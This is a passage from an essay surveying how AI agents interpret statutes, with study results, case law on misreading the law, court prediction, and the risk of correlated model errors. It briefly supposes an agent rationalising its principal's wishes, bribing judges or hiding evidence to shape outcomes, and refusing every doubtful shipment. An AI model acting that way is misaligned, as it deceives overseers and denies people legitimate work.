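He and colleagues also looked at which approach the models take when they aren't given one. In conversations where a model's narrow and broad readings gave opposite answers, they checked which reading matched the answer it gave without any method. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, although for some rules most of them leaned towards the narrow one. An agent whose developer doesn't choose between textualism and purposivism will therefore still have some tendency of its own, which may vary by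 rule and by model.

The table measures only agreement, and another part of the study shows that interpretations can agree without being accurate. He et al. had a model rewrite ambiguous rules until different methods of interpretation gave the same result. Some of the new versions were sensible. For example, a rule that replies must "minimize overall threats to humanity" became one about prioritising actions that reduce global risks, and disagreement fell from 0.41 to 0.03. But one procedure turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a demand that every reply include an "original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but the new rule no longer serves the original purpose.

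### Where models vary less than people

If several AI agents all read a statute the same way, they may all make the same mistake, so it matters whether models vary as much as people do. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models from 2024 and 2025 with 500 people. They asked for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, though about half of the people were asked for the ideal amount instead. Each model answered every question 20 times, without explaining its reasoning.

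The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models' answers were usually closer together. Nearly all of the models' answers about how much notice a landlord should give were 24 hours. The table shows the median answer for five questions, with the typical distance from that median in brackets.

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
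| Length of a police traffic stop, in minutes | 12 (3) | 15 (0) |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% (5) | 5% (2) |
| Likelihood that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% (25) | 30% (10) |
| Wait before a criminal trial, in weeks | 6 (4) | 12 (4) |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal, in days | 10 (8) | 90 (60) |

Patel and colleagues list this measure of spread for 22 of the questions. The models varied less than people on 13, equally on four and more on five, including the question about the detention of immigrants.

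Patel and colleagues interpret the clustering as a sign that models treat a flexible standard as if it were a fixed rule. But the models may have remembered some actual rules. Many state laws require a landlord to give 24 hours' notice, and US immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. They think the answers to such questions are unlikely to be in the training data. That seems right for how many loud events a football field should hold each year, but less so for notice periods and detention.

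Recall of the law may also partly explain why Patel and colleagues found that the models favoured the government and companies more than people did. An answer of 90 days that repeats the figure in the statute isn't evidence of siding with the government. Recall doesn't so easily explain why the models set car makers' safety spending at a third of the amount people chose. Patel and colleagues treat the tendency as preliminary, because they didn't write the questions to detect it and didn't ask the participants about their politics.

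### Models as graders of legal reasoning

Developers often use one model to grade another, which raises the question of whether model graders agree with human ones. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 analyse recent free speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three other models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) graded its analyses of 22 cases against the court's own reasoning.

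Raina and colleagues measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. When grading how thoroughly GPT-5.4 had handled each step of the analysis, the models agreed with one another at 0.41 and the students at 0.09. Yet each model's grades correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the models' consistency reflected a pattern they shared rather than agreement with human judgment.

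The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the figures. The students gave almost everything a 4 or a 5 out of 5, so they would often have agreed by chance, and the coefficient discounts agreement expected by chance. Their grades were actually within one point of each other 87% of the time. The models agreed no more than the students did on whether the analyses were concise, with a coefficient of 0.08 compared with the students' 0.11.

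The low correlations also have a statistical limit. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's grade, the reliability of an average of three is about

(3 × 0.09)/(1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23.

Even a perfect grader's scores would then have a correlation of only about √0.23, or 0.48, with the students' average. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is not far below that. The study gives developers good reason to check model graders against people, but it can't show how far the models' shared pattern departs from human judgment, because it lacked graders who used enough of the scale.

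Its findings about GPT-5.4's own analyses are more directly relevant to purpose. GPT-5.4 predicted the court's decision correctly in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt, while always predicting a violation would have been correct in 77%. The students' grades for its reasoning were almost unrelated to whether its prediction was correct.

In one case, a Turkish prison withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The court accepted the restriction because large bundles of printouts can hide messages from outside, and the staff couldn't reasonably check them all. Two of GPT-5.4's analyses got a low grade for this part of the case. According to Raina and colleagues, the analyses went through the correct legal steps but missed the practical need behind the restriction. GPT-5.4 had less to work with than the judges did, because it was given only the court's summary of the facts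 and the relevant law, not the two sides' arguments.

### Opinions on which human readers split

An agent that can't be sure of a statute's purpose should at least be less confident when informed people disagree about it. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with ten models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Three law-trained annotators read the majority opinion and the dissent in 110 US Supreme Court cases. For each opinion, they answered 14 questions about the writer's approach, including whether the writer followed the text or the purpose behind it. They could also answer that it was hard to say.

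Two annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time, but 76% to 81% of the time on the question about text and purpose. That question was also among the five on which the models agreed most with the annotators, with agreement of 75% to 79%. The models could therefore recognise a textualist or purposivist opinion about as reliably as the annotators could.

All ten models chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators had split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers. This is encouraging for an agent that has to know when to stop and ask. Most of the models' disagreements with annotators were mild, because the model was unsure where the annotator had picked a side. But when GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models disagreed with an annotator, they most often chose the opposite side.

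Recognising that a judge relied on purpose is much easier than working out a statute's purpose, because the opinion usually explains what the judge thought the purpose was. Zheng and colleagues came closer to testing interpretation when they gave the models only the facts and the legal question and asked how a justice would answer. The models gave the Supreme Court's answer 91% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 97% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have matched the Court 57% of the time.

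Zheng and colleagues attribute the models' 91% score on cases that divided the justices mostly to recall rather than reasoning. All the cases came from before July 2025, and the opinions are public, so the training data probably included discussion of them. The same problem affects any test that uses famous decisions. For example, a model may correctly explain the purpose of the 1869 Act in *Gorris v Scott*, including whom the pens protected, only because thousands of law students have written about it.

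The models could also adopt another judge's approach. Zheng and colleagues gave them a profile of an unnamed justice, built from earlier opinions, that recorded leanings such as textualism or deference to the government. When that justice had dissented, the models' accuracy rose from 9% to 41%. When the justice had written for the majority, it fell from 91% to 83%. Overall accuracy rose from 50% to 62%. A profile that merely confused the models would have left it at 50%, because each case has two opposite answers. The same model can therefore answer the same legal question differently depending on the legal philosophy in its instructions, as judges with different philosophies do.

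### The missing test of protective purpose

None of these experiments tests whether a model can identify whom a statute protects and from what kind of harm. The experiments using the war crimes appeal and the car accident test whether a model follows the law supplied with a case, and those using insurance claims test ordinary meaning. The broad instruction that He and colleagues used does require the model to consider what a rule is for, but their rules are about chatbots, have no legislative history and don't identify a protected class. A model could do well on all of these tests and still be unable to tell whether a statute requires a label on a solvent drum to protect the driver or to help the tax inspector.

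The experiments also don't show whether models read statutes with a political slant. The closest evidence is the tendency to favour the government and companies in the reasonableness survey, but that survey contained no statutes. A proper test would vary only which political side benefits from a reading, as Kahan and colleagues did with judges.

A researcher could test how a model handles protective purpose by using pairs of invented cases that no model could have seen in training. In one pair, the statute and the breach would be the same but the harm would differ, with sheep drowning in one case and catching a disease in the other. In another pair, the facts would be the same, but the committee report would describe a warehouse poisoning in one case and a loss of tax revenue in the other. Because the researcher writes both the statute and its history, she can make one purpose clear enough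 to give the case a right answer, which cases under real statutes often lack. She could also write some histories that support both purposes equally, to see whether the model becomes less confident.

The researcher should count a pair as correct only if the model gets both cases right. An agent that always refuses to ship the drums would get half of the cases right but none of the pairs. Judges could take the same test, which would give the first direct comparison between people and models on the question the protective-purpose filter depends on.

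## What the law expects of people when judges disagree

The experiments and voting studies use judges as the comparison, but an AI agent on a dispatch desk isn't in a judge's position. A judge hears both sides before deciding what the statute means for the parties. The manager who wants to ship the unlabelled drums has to act before a court rules. If a court later reads the label rule against him, his company is liable, whereas a judge who misreads the rule risks only a reversal.

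The manager also has options that a judge lacks. A judge who hears the poisoned driver's claim must accept or reject it, so she may have to decide what the label rule is for. The manager can have someone write the maker's name and batch number on each drum by hand, which complies with the rule whatever its purpose. An agent that misreads purposes as often as judges do might still break the law much less often than that, as long as it looks for such alternatives. They aren't always cheap. In *Stanley*, the Florida city could have avoided all legal risk only by paying for insurance that, according to the Supreme Court, the retired firefighter couldn't claim under the Act.

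A lawyer is a closer match for an AI agent than a judge is, because both the lawyer and the agent have to form a view before any court rules. But a lawyer usually tells the client how strong his position is and leaves the decision to him, while an agent may have to assess the position and make the decision itself. The nearest human equivalent is probably a company or an official with access to legal advice. Several legal rules govern how much blame they bear for misreading the law, and under some of these rules, disagreement among judges counts as evidence that the mistake was forgivable.

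### Police who pick the losing side

In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), police brought a reporter and a photographer from the *Washington Post* into a house while looking for a suspect. The suspect's father sued, and the lower courts disagreed about whether the officers were immune, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wilson v. Layne*. The Supreme Court unanimously held that bringing the journalists along was unconstitutional, but it also held that the officers did not have to pay damages, as Prison Legal News' *US Supreme Court Holds Media Ride-Alongs Unconstitutional* (1999) reported.

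The immunity holding rested partly on disagreement among judges. Federal appeals courts had reached opposite conclusions about police bringing journalists on raids, and the Court thought it unfair to make officers pay damages for picking the losing side of a question that divided judges. The disagreement arose after the search, so the officers couldn't have relied on it, but the Court treated it as evidence that the law was already unclear at the time.

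A rule called qualified immunity protected the officers. It covers officials unless they violate a right that the law had clearly established at the time. The legal scholar Armacost explains it as a way of judging fault. It seems unfair to hold officials to rules they couldn't reasonably have known, so courts look at how clear the law was rather than what the official was thinking.

Qualified immunity protects an official from damages but doesn't permit the conduct. Blum's *The Qualified Immunity Defense* explains that the immunity doesn't apply when someone asks a court to order an official to stop, and that a city can't use it at all. After *Wilson*, a court could have ordered any police force that still brought journalists into homes to stop, and the next officer to do it could no longer claim the law was unclear.

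A court can also grant immunity without deciding whether the act was legal. In *Stanton v. Sims* (2013), a California officer chased a man suspected of a minor offence into a private yard without a warrant, and the homeowner sued. The Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, describes courts around the country as "sharply divided" on whether police may do this. Two California appeal court decisions had allowed it, and the justices found it especially troubling that the Ninth Circuit would make an officer pay damages for conduct that courts in his own state considered lawful. They granted him immunity but expressed no view on whether he had broken the law, so an officer in the same position the next day would have known that he probably wouldn't have to pay, but not whether he could legally enter the yard.

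This reasoning doesn't apply well to an AI agent. Armacost is concerned with fairness to a person who would otherwise suffer for an honest mistake, and an agent has no money or career to lose. That concern might justify protecting the agent's principal from damages, but it doesn't help decide whether the agent should open the gate.

### Companies that misread a statute

In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a similar idea to a company, in a dispute partly about whom a statute protects. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an insurer to notify a consumer if it takes "adverse action", such as an "increase" in what it charges, because of the consumer's credit report. Safeco charged some new customers more than its best rates without notifying them. It reasoned that the duty applied only to existing customers, because a first price can't be an increase.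 The Court disagreed, partly because nothing in the Act's statement of purpose suggested excluding first-time customers.

Safeco still won. A consumer can recover actual losses if the insurer broke the Act negligently. If the breach was willful, the consumer can instead claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and possibly punitive damages as well. For 10,000 customers, the fixed sums alone would total $1 million to $10 million. The Court held that "willful" includes reckless breaches, but that Safeco's reading, though wrong, was "not objectively unreasonable" and so not reckless. The text didn't specify a starting point for measuring an increase, and neither an appeals court nor the responsible agency had given authoritative guidance. The trial judge had also agreed with Safeco.

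The excuse therefore covered only the heavier remedies. A customer could still recover money he proved he had lost because of a careless misreading. Any insurer that kept omitting the notices after 2007 would have had no reasonable reading to rely on.

Counting a judge's agreement in a company's favour makes sense, since it is hard to call a reading reckless if a judge adopted it after hearing both sides. But it gives a generous test if one judge is enough. Suppose that each of 20 trial judges independently has a 5% chance of adopting a certain wrong reading. The chance that at least one of them does so is

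1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64%.

The wrong reading would gain judicial support more often than not, even though judges are 95% reliable. *Safeco* avoids the worst of this problem because the Court also required a basis in the statute's text and considered the available guidance.

The Court also said that the company's private intentions didn't matter if its reading was reasonable. *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) shows the limits of that approach. The False Claims Act forbids "knowingly" submitting false claims to the government for payment, and the case concerned the prices that pharmacies reported to health programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* (2023), the justices unanimously held that a defendant's actual beliefs count. A company that thinks its claims are false can't escape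 liability by pointing to a reasonable reading that would make them true.

Two companies might submit identical claims under an ambiguous rule. The first believes its reading of the rule, while the second thinks its claims are probably false, and its lawyers only later find the first company's reading. *Safeco*'s approach would excuse both companies, but *SuperValu*'s would excuse only the first. The cases interpret different statutes, so they don't conflict, but *SuperValu* seems more relevant to an agent that reasons in writing before it acts, because such an agent could easily produce a respectable argument for almost anything its principal wants. O'Keefe and colleagues share this concern and want a way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation or merely rationalising.

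### Tax returns and degrees of confidence

US tax law comes closest to attaching consequences to how likely a reading is to be right. People must file returns long before a court considers their deductions, many of which are debatable. The Tax Adviser explains that practitioners describe a position's strength with terms based on how likely it is to succeed if challenged, though some of these terms lack clear definitions.

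One important standard is "substantial authority". Under an older regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial authority*, it is less strict than a greater than 50% likelihood of winning in court but stricter than a "reasonable basis". A reasonable basis requires more than a "merely arguable" position, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The regulations don't give exact odds for these terms, but practitioners estimate them. The table uses the rough figures in Wood LLP's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before* and shows what usually happens if a court rejects an ordinary deduction that substantially reduced the tax bill.

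| Strength of the position | Rough chance of winning | Extra tax | Penalty for understating tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not frivolous | 10–20% | Due | Yes |
| Reasonable basis | 20–25% | Due | Only if the return didn't disclose the position |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | Due | No |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Due | No |

The current regulation, in the eCFR, does this by calculating the penalty as if the taxpayer had properly reported any item with substantial authority. If a business reports $100,000 in tax and a court decides it owed $150,000, the usual penalty is 20% of the $50,000 shortfall, or $10,000. With substantial authority, the business avoids the penalty but still owes the $50,000 plus interest.

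A taxpayer may therefore claim a deduction with only about a 40% chance of winning, without facing this penalty. That is closer to permission than anything in *Wilson* or *Safeco*. The rule works because money can repair almost all the harm a wrong tax return does. A 40% chance of being right about the label rule would be a poor reason to send out the drums if being wrong could poison a driver. The disclosure rule is easier to apply outside tax. It lets someone act on a weaker reading if she tells the authorities what she is doing, so that they can object.

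### When a mistake excuses nothing

All these protections are exceptions to the general rule that a mistake about the law, however reasonable, is no excuse. Some crimes, including tax evasion, require proof that the defendant knew of the legal duty, but most don't.

Disagreement among judges doesn't necessarily protect someone who misreads a statute. In *Jerman v. Carlisle* (2010), a law firm collecting a debt told a homeowner that it would assume the debt was valid unless she disputed it in writing. Courts disagreed about whether the federal debt collection statute allowed the firm to require a written dispute. The statute has a defence for unintentional errors made in good faith, but the Supreme Court held that this defence doesn't cover misreading the statute itself, so the firm could be liable even though some courts had read the statute the same way.

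*Heien v. North Carolina* (2014) shows how a reasonable misreading of a law can have different consequences for an official and a citizen. A police officer stopped a car because one of its brake lights was out, then found cocaine inside. A state appeals court held that the vehicle code required only one working light because it referred to a "stop lamp" in the singular. The Supreme Court still upheld the stop because the officer's mistake was reasonable. The mistake therefore didn't just protect the officer from damages, but made the stop itself lawful. However, the Court said a driver who reasonably thought he needed only one light couldn't escape a ticket if the law required two, and the officer couldn't issue a valid ticket if the law required only one.

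The driver's position is more relevant to a company's agent. The law mostly expects people to interpret a statute correctly or face the consequences, and it reduces those consequences only in particular fields. Although it doesn't expect people to read statutes as accurately as judges do, they aren't excused merely because judges would have struggled too.

### Predicting what a court would decide

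People who have to act before a court rules often try to predict the ruling. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, turned this into a theory of law in 1897. He suggested looking at law from the viewpoint of a bad man who cares only about what will happen to him. He called a legal duty "nothing but a prediction" that a court will make a person suffer for doing or omitting something.

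O'Keefe and colleagues consider a version of this problem in their research agenda. Their Question 4 is how a law-following agent should decide whether an action is likely to be illegal. The agent could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. It might also conclude that the law has no answer. They find it more intuitively appealing for the agent to act on its prediction of how a court would decide, because this ties its decisions to a human source of authority.

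An agent that predicted the court's decision would use whatever mix of methods it expected the court to use, so its developer would also not have to choose between textualism and purposivism. Lawfare's workshop proceedings leave that choice open.

Unlike Holmes's bad man, a law-following agent has to predict how a court would rule if the question reached it, however unlikely a lawsuit is. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a court would find a shipment illegal, but only a 5% chance that anyone would sue. The bad man faces a 4% risk of losing in court and might well ship. An AI henchman reasons the same way, but a law-following agent has to use the 80%.

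Some legal questions will never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important practical limit on predicting rulings, because many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely to come before a court in a form it can decide. Prediction is therefore least useful in government, where they most want AI agents to follow the law. An agent could still ask how a court would rule if it heard the case, but there may be few earlier rulings to base the answer on.

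A second difficulty is that an agent could make its prediction come true. It might expect a favourable outcome because it could bribe a judge, hide evidence or persuade the president to grant a pardon. None of this would make the conduct legal, so the agent has to leave these possibilities out of its prediction.

O'Keefe and colleagues point out that federal courts already make predictions under a similar restriction. When a federal court hears a dispute governed by state law and the state's decisions are inconclusive, it makes an "*Erie* guess" about how the state's highest court would rule. The federal court may not base this guess on how easily the deciding justice could be bribed.

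A judge's politics are a harder case than bribery. Because of the party gap, an agent could sometimes predict more accurately by counting a court's Republican and Democratic appointees. This involves no improper influence, but the agent would treat the same shipment as legal or illegal depending on who had won past elections. A rule that allowed only legal considerations would avoid this but lose some accuracy.

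If every agent obeys the ruling it expects, courts could also take longer to correct bad precedents, because fewer disputes would reach a judge. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

### How well people and machines predict courts

The best-known test of legal forecasting covered the Supreme Court term that began in October 2002. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) compared a statistical model's forecasts with those of 83 legal experts, 38 of whom had clerked for Supreme Court justices. The researchers published each forecast before oral argument in the case.

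The model was trained on the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. It used six simple facts about each new case, including the type of party on each side, the circuit the case came from and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. It did not use the text of the statute or the arguments, whereas the experts could read anything they liked.

| | Model | Experts |
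|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of whether the Court would affirm or reverse | 75.0% | 59.1% |
| Correct predictions of individual justices' votes | 66.7% | 67.9% |

The experts predicted votes about as well as the model but were worse at predicting outcomes, largely because they had trouble with the justices in the middle. They were least accurate about Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote often decided the case. They did better than the model in technical cases about courts' powers and procedures, where the details of the text and precedents probably mattered more.

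The model's lead is less impressive than it looks. If the Supreme Court reversed about as often in 2002 as it has since 2007, roughly 71% of the time, a forecaster who always predicted reversal would have nearly matched the model and easily beaten the experts. A majority vote of the experts' forecasts was right in 40 of the 68 cases, wrong in 21 and tied in seven, and the model's lead over that vote was not statistically significant.

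The model would be no help on the dispatch desk because most of its inputs, such as the lower court's ruling and which side appealed, don't exist until a dispute has been through the courts. The experts' difficulties are more relevant, though the Supreme Court's cases are far harder than most questions an agent would face.

Lawyers also tend to overestimate their chances. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers with cases heading for trial to state a minimum goal and how confident they were of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and the more experienced ones were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to list reasons they might fail didn't help. The goals depended on evidence, juries and settlement talks as well as law, so the study doesn't measure confidence about statutes alone, but it suggests that an agent trained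 to sound like an experienced lawyer would learn the wrong level of confidence.

Recent results don't yet establish that language models predict better. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested probably remembered many of the Supreme Court cases they got right, and in the study by Raina and colleagues GPT-5.4 did little better on recent European cases than always predicting a violation. A fairer test would follow Martin and colleagues in recording forecasts before the court decides, and would compare the models' forecasts with a simple rule such as "always reverse".

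### Predicting before anyone knows the judges

Even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong if it had to predict before the court chose the judges. Suppose the drums are in a circuit that has never interpreted the label rule. A share *s* of its judges would read the rule as a safety measure, and the rest would read it as a tax measure. If the court is large, picks three judges at random and each votes according to her own view, the chance that the panel reads it as a safety measure is

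3*s*<sup>2</sup> − 2*s*<sup>3</sup>.

If *s* is 60%, the chance is about 65%, so an agent that knew exactly what every judge thought would predict "safety measure" and still be wrong about 35% of the time. If 90% of the judges agreed, it would be wrong about 3% of the time.

A party gap limits accuracy in the same way. Suppose a single judge will decide each case and is equally likely to be a Democratic or a Republican appointee. If the two would disagree in a share *D* of cases, any prediction made before the draw will be wrong in half of those, so accuracy can't exceed

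1 − *D*/2.

*D* is at least as large as the gap between the two groups' rates, so a 14-point gap limits accuracy to 93%, and the true limit could be much lower.

A circuit split creates little uncertainty within a circuit that has already ruled. Before the Supreme Court decided *Stanley*, lawyers in New York and Florida could each have predicted their own circuit's answer fairly confidently. Prediction is harder when nobody knows where the lawsuit will be filed. If four circuits read the label rule as a tax measure, two read it as a safety measure, and a suit is equally likely in any of them, the best single prediction is right only two-thirds of the time. Instead of relying on that prediction, an agent that ships drums through all six could follow the stricter reading everywhere or find out where each drum is going.

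These limits on accuracy don't prevent an agent from being well calibrated. If it thinks there is a 65% chance that a court will adopt the safety reading, it can say so, and it can be right about the odds over many such cases even though it can't know which panel will hear any one of them.

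## Whether AI agents should meet the same standard, a higher one or a different one

The legal rules for police, companies and taxpayers determine how much blame a person bears for misreading a statute, but not how well an AI agent should read one. Some scholars would hold agents to the standard people already meet, while others want a higher one. Another approach is to judge an agent more by what it does when it is unsure than by how often it is right.

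### The same standard as people

AI systems now work in many areas where human behaviour has set the norm. American law often judges that behaviour by what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances, and Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that the same test offers useful guidance for AI. Applying this argument to the reading of statutes takes two premises:

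- It is unfair or pointless to demand better readings than courts produce, because courts are the best institution people have for the task.
- Duties shouldn't grow or shrink when an agent replaces a person. A driver overcome by fumes from an unlabelled drum is equally hurt whether a manager or an agent sent it out.

Fairness is a weak reason to limit what we demand of an agent, since the agent has nothing to lose and a developer who finds the standard too hard can choose not to sell the agent. A better reason is that some demands are pointless, because no reader, however capable, can find the single purpose of a statute that never had one. But this limits only how accurately an agent can identify a statute's purpose. An agent can still get the drums labelled even if it can't tell what the label rule is for.

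The premise about equal duties does not specify which person the agent should match. According to a review on Jotwell, the legal scholar Choi raises a version of this question about AI developers. Under the ordinary standard, a jury decides whether the developer acted reasonably, while under a professional standard, the profession's own customs determine what is required. The same choice arises for an agent on a dispatch desk. A jury might forgive a dispatcher who never looked up the committee reports on the label rule, but would probably expect a lawyer advising on the shipment to have read them.

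There is some evidence that models can match ordinary people's judgments of reasonableness. The workshop proceedings published by Lawfare describe a study by Yonathan Arbel of how people and models decide whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. Human jurors give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness, and the models did too. Most scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more, so an agent that matches people this closely will also copy what many of them consider a mistake.

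The main reply is that people tolerate judges' errors because of the system around the judges. The losing side can appeal, a colleague can dissent, the majority has to publish its reasons, and the judges are lawfully appointed. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) points out that institutions usually settle ambiguous terms through recognised procedures with identifiable authors, so others can contest the result, and that a model's reading usually lacks these safeguards. Courts can also leave a question open, for example by deciding a case on narrow grounds or declining to hear it yet.

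This reply is stronger against an AI judge than against an AI dispatcher. The human manager wasn't appointed to interpret statutes either, and he doesn't publish reasons. If he misreads the label rule and someone gets hurt, the victim can sue and a court can correct him. The same could happen after an agent's mistake. But a manager's mistake affects one warehouse, while a popular agent could repeat its mistake at thousands of them before the first case reaches a judge. Needless refusals may never reach court, because few customers sue over a late delivery.

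### A higher standard

Diamantis (*Reasonable AI*, 2025) argues that comparing AI with reasonable people sets too low a standard, because AI "can and should outperform humans on many tasks". Comparing it only with other AI is often impossible, since there may be too few similar systems. He would therefore call an AI system negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for humans and AI systems doing the same activity.

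Suppose human dispatchers handle nine million shipments a year and cause 10 injuries per million, while AI agents handle one million and cause 4. Together they cause 94 injuries in ten million shipments, or 9.4 per million. A new agent that causes 7 per million passes the test. If the other agents later take over nine million of the ten million shipments, the combined rate falls to 4.6 and the same agent fails. Diamantis counts this tightening as an advantage of his standard. He also thinks it would encourage firms to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and only those.

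A large agent is part of its own yardstick under this test. If it handles a share *s* of shipments at an injury rate *a*, and everyone else has a rate *b*, the combined rate is

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*.

The agent's rate is higher than the combined rate only if *a* is greater than *b*, so the test in effect compares the agent with everyone else. The test stops working once one agent handles every shipment, because that agent's rate then equals the combined rate and the agent can never count as negligent, however many people it hurts.

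Karni Chagal-Feferkorn supports a higher standard by analogy with professionals. The law holds doctors to a higher standard than laypeople, and specialists to a higher standard than other doctors. In a passage quoted in Lawfare's proceedings, she suggests that it might hold algorithms to a higher standard still. In *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021), she concludes that the reasonableness standard generally suits self-learning systems if it takes account of how they differ from people. Under her proposal, the more reasonably the algorithm behaved, the less care the law would require of its developer.

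These arguments work best for harms that people can count. Misreadings of a statute's purpose are much harder to count, because nobody has a list of correct readings to check against. An agent that ships 10,000 unlabelled drums without an accident has an injury rate of zero, but if the label rule protects drivers, the agent has broken the law 10,000 times. An agent that refuses every doubtful shipment also has an injury rate of zero, so Diamantis's measure would treat the two agents as equally good.

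Koopman and Widen (2024) warn in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that it is hard to build a like-for-like baseline of human drivers, and that a lower total risk can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. The same could happen with statutes. Suppose human dispatchers misread 5% of safety rules and 15% of tax rules, while an agent misreads 8% and 2%. If the two kinds of rule are equally common, the agent halves the overall error rate from 10% to 5% but puts drivers in more danger because it misreads more safety rules.

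A higher standard is still workable where an answer exists. If the local circuit has already decided whom the label rule protects, or if the statute has a preamble like the one in *Gorris v Scott*, a developer can test whether the agent finds and follows that answer. GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident problem suggests that the human success rate would be far too low a standard in such cases. A higher standard could also apply to the agent's research, much as courts judge a lawyer by the care she took and not by whether she won. An agent can read every committee report on a rule before each new kind of shipment, which no dispatcher has time to do, so requiring this seems reasonable.

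### When every agent makes the same mistake

Another reason to demand more of agents than of people is that many agents may run on the same model. Suppose 100 companies each use an agent that has a 10% chance of misreading any given statute. If the agents err independently, about ten of them misread a typical statute, with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3.

The number who are wrong will therefore usually be between about 4 and 16. If all 100 share one model and always give the same answer, the average is still ten, but for each statute either all of them are wrong or none are. The standard deviation is then 100 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 30.

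Real agents will probably fall between these extremes. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the standard deviation is 3 × √(1 + 99*ρ*).

| Correlation between two agents' errors | Average number wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 13.7 |
| 0.77 | 10 | 26.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |

Sharing a model doesn't increase the average number of mistakes, and it makes all the agents more likely to be right about the same statute. If each of 100 agents reads 90% of statutes correctly, the chance that all of them read a given statute correctly is 90% when they share a model and about 0.003% when their errors are independent.

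Agents that share a model can no longer catch one another's mistakes. If a company asks three independent agents about the label rule and follows the majority, its chance of error falls from 10% to 2.8%. If the three share a model, the chance of error stays at 10%. Suppose instead that the three agents give the same answer 77% of the time because of something they have in common, and answer independently the rest of the time. The majority is then wrong in about 8.3% of cases, so the two extra agents add very little.

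*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) extends this worry to the courts. If an agent that acts under a statute and an agent that helps write judicial opinions have the same base model, they share its legal values and quirks. A driver who challenges the first agent's reading of the label rule might then lose because the second agent makes the same mistake.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Several recent studies have measured how often different models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from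 different companies. Better models may therefore still make the same mistakes as each other.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the models have in common, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters who say 50% every time would therefore have perfectly correlated errors merely because neither knows anything. The human range also comes from a separate study, and the models are now old.

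The most serious challenge to these findings is that models may give the same wrong answers because some questions are hard, just as two students can fail the same difficult exam question without copying from each other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two sets of test questions that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for how difficult each answer choice was. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

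A second experiment by Jo and colleagues shows why this doesn't settle the matter. They had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, but the correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. If every available model misreads a statute for the same bad reason, a researcher using this method will conclude that the statute is difficult. Similarly, a court's votes can't reveal an error that all its judges share.

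The newest evidence suggests that choosing models carefully somewhat reduces the mistakes they share. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and adjusted for how likely other models were to choose each wrong answer. They also measured how similar the models' writing was, using a program that compresses text by finding repeated patterns. On a scale where 0 means no more shared mistakes than chance would produce and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 and the least similar scored 0.086. If the similarity causes the shared mistakes, choosing dissimilar models might avoid about half of those beyond chance.

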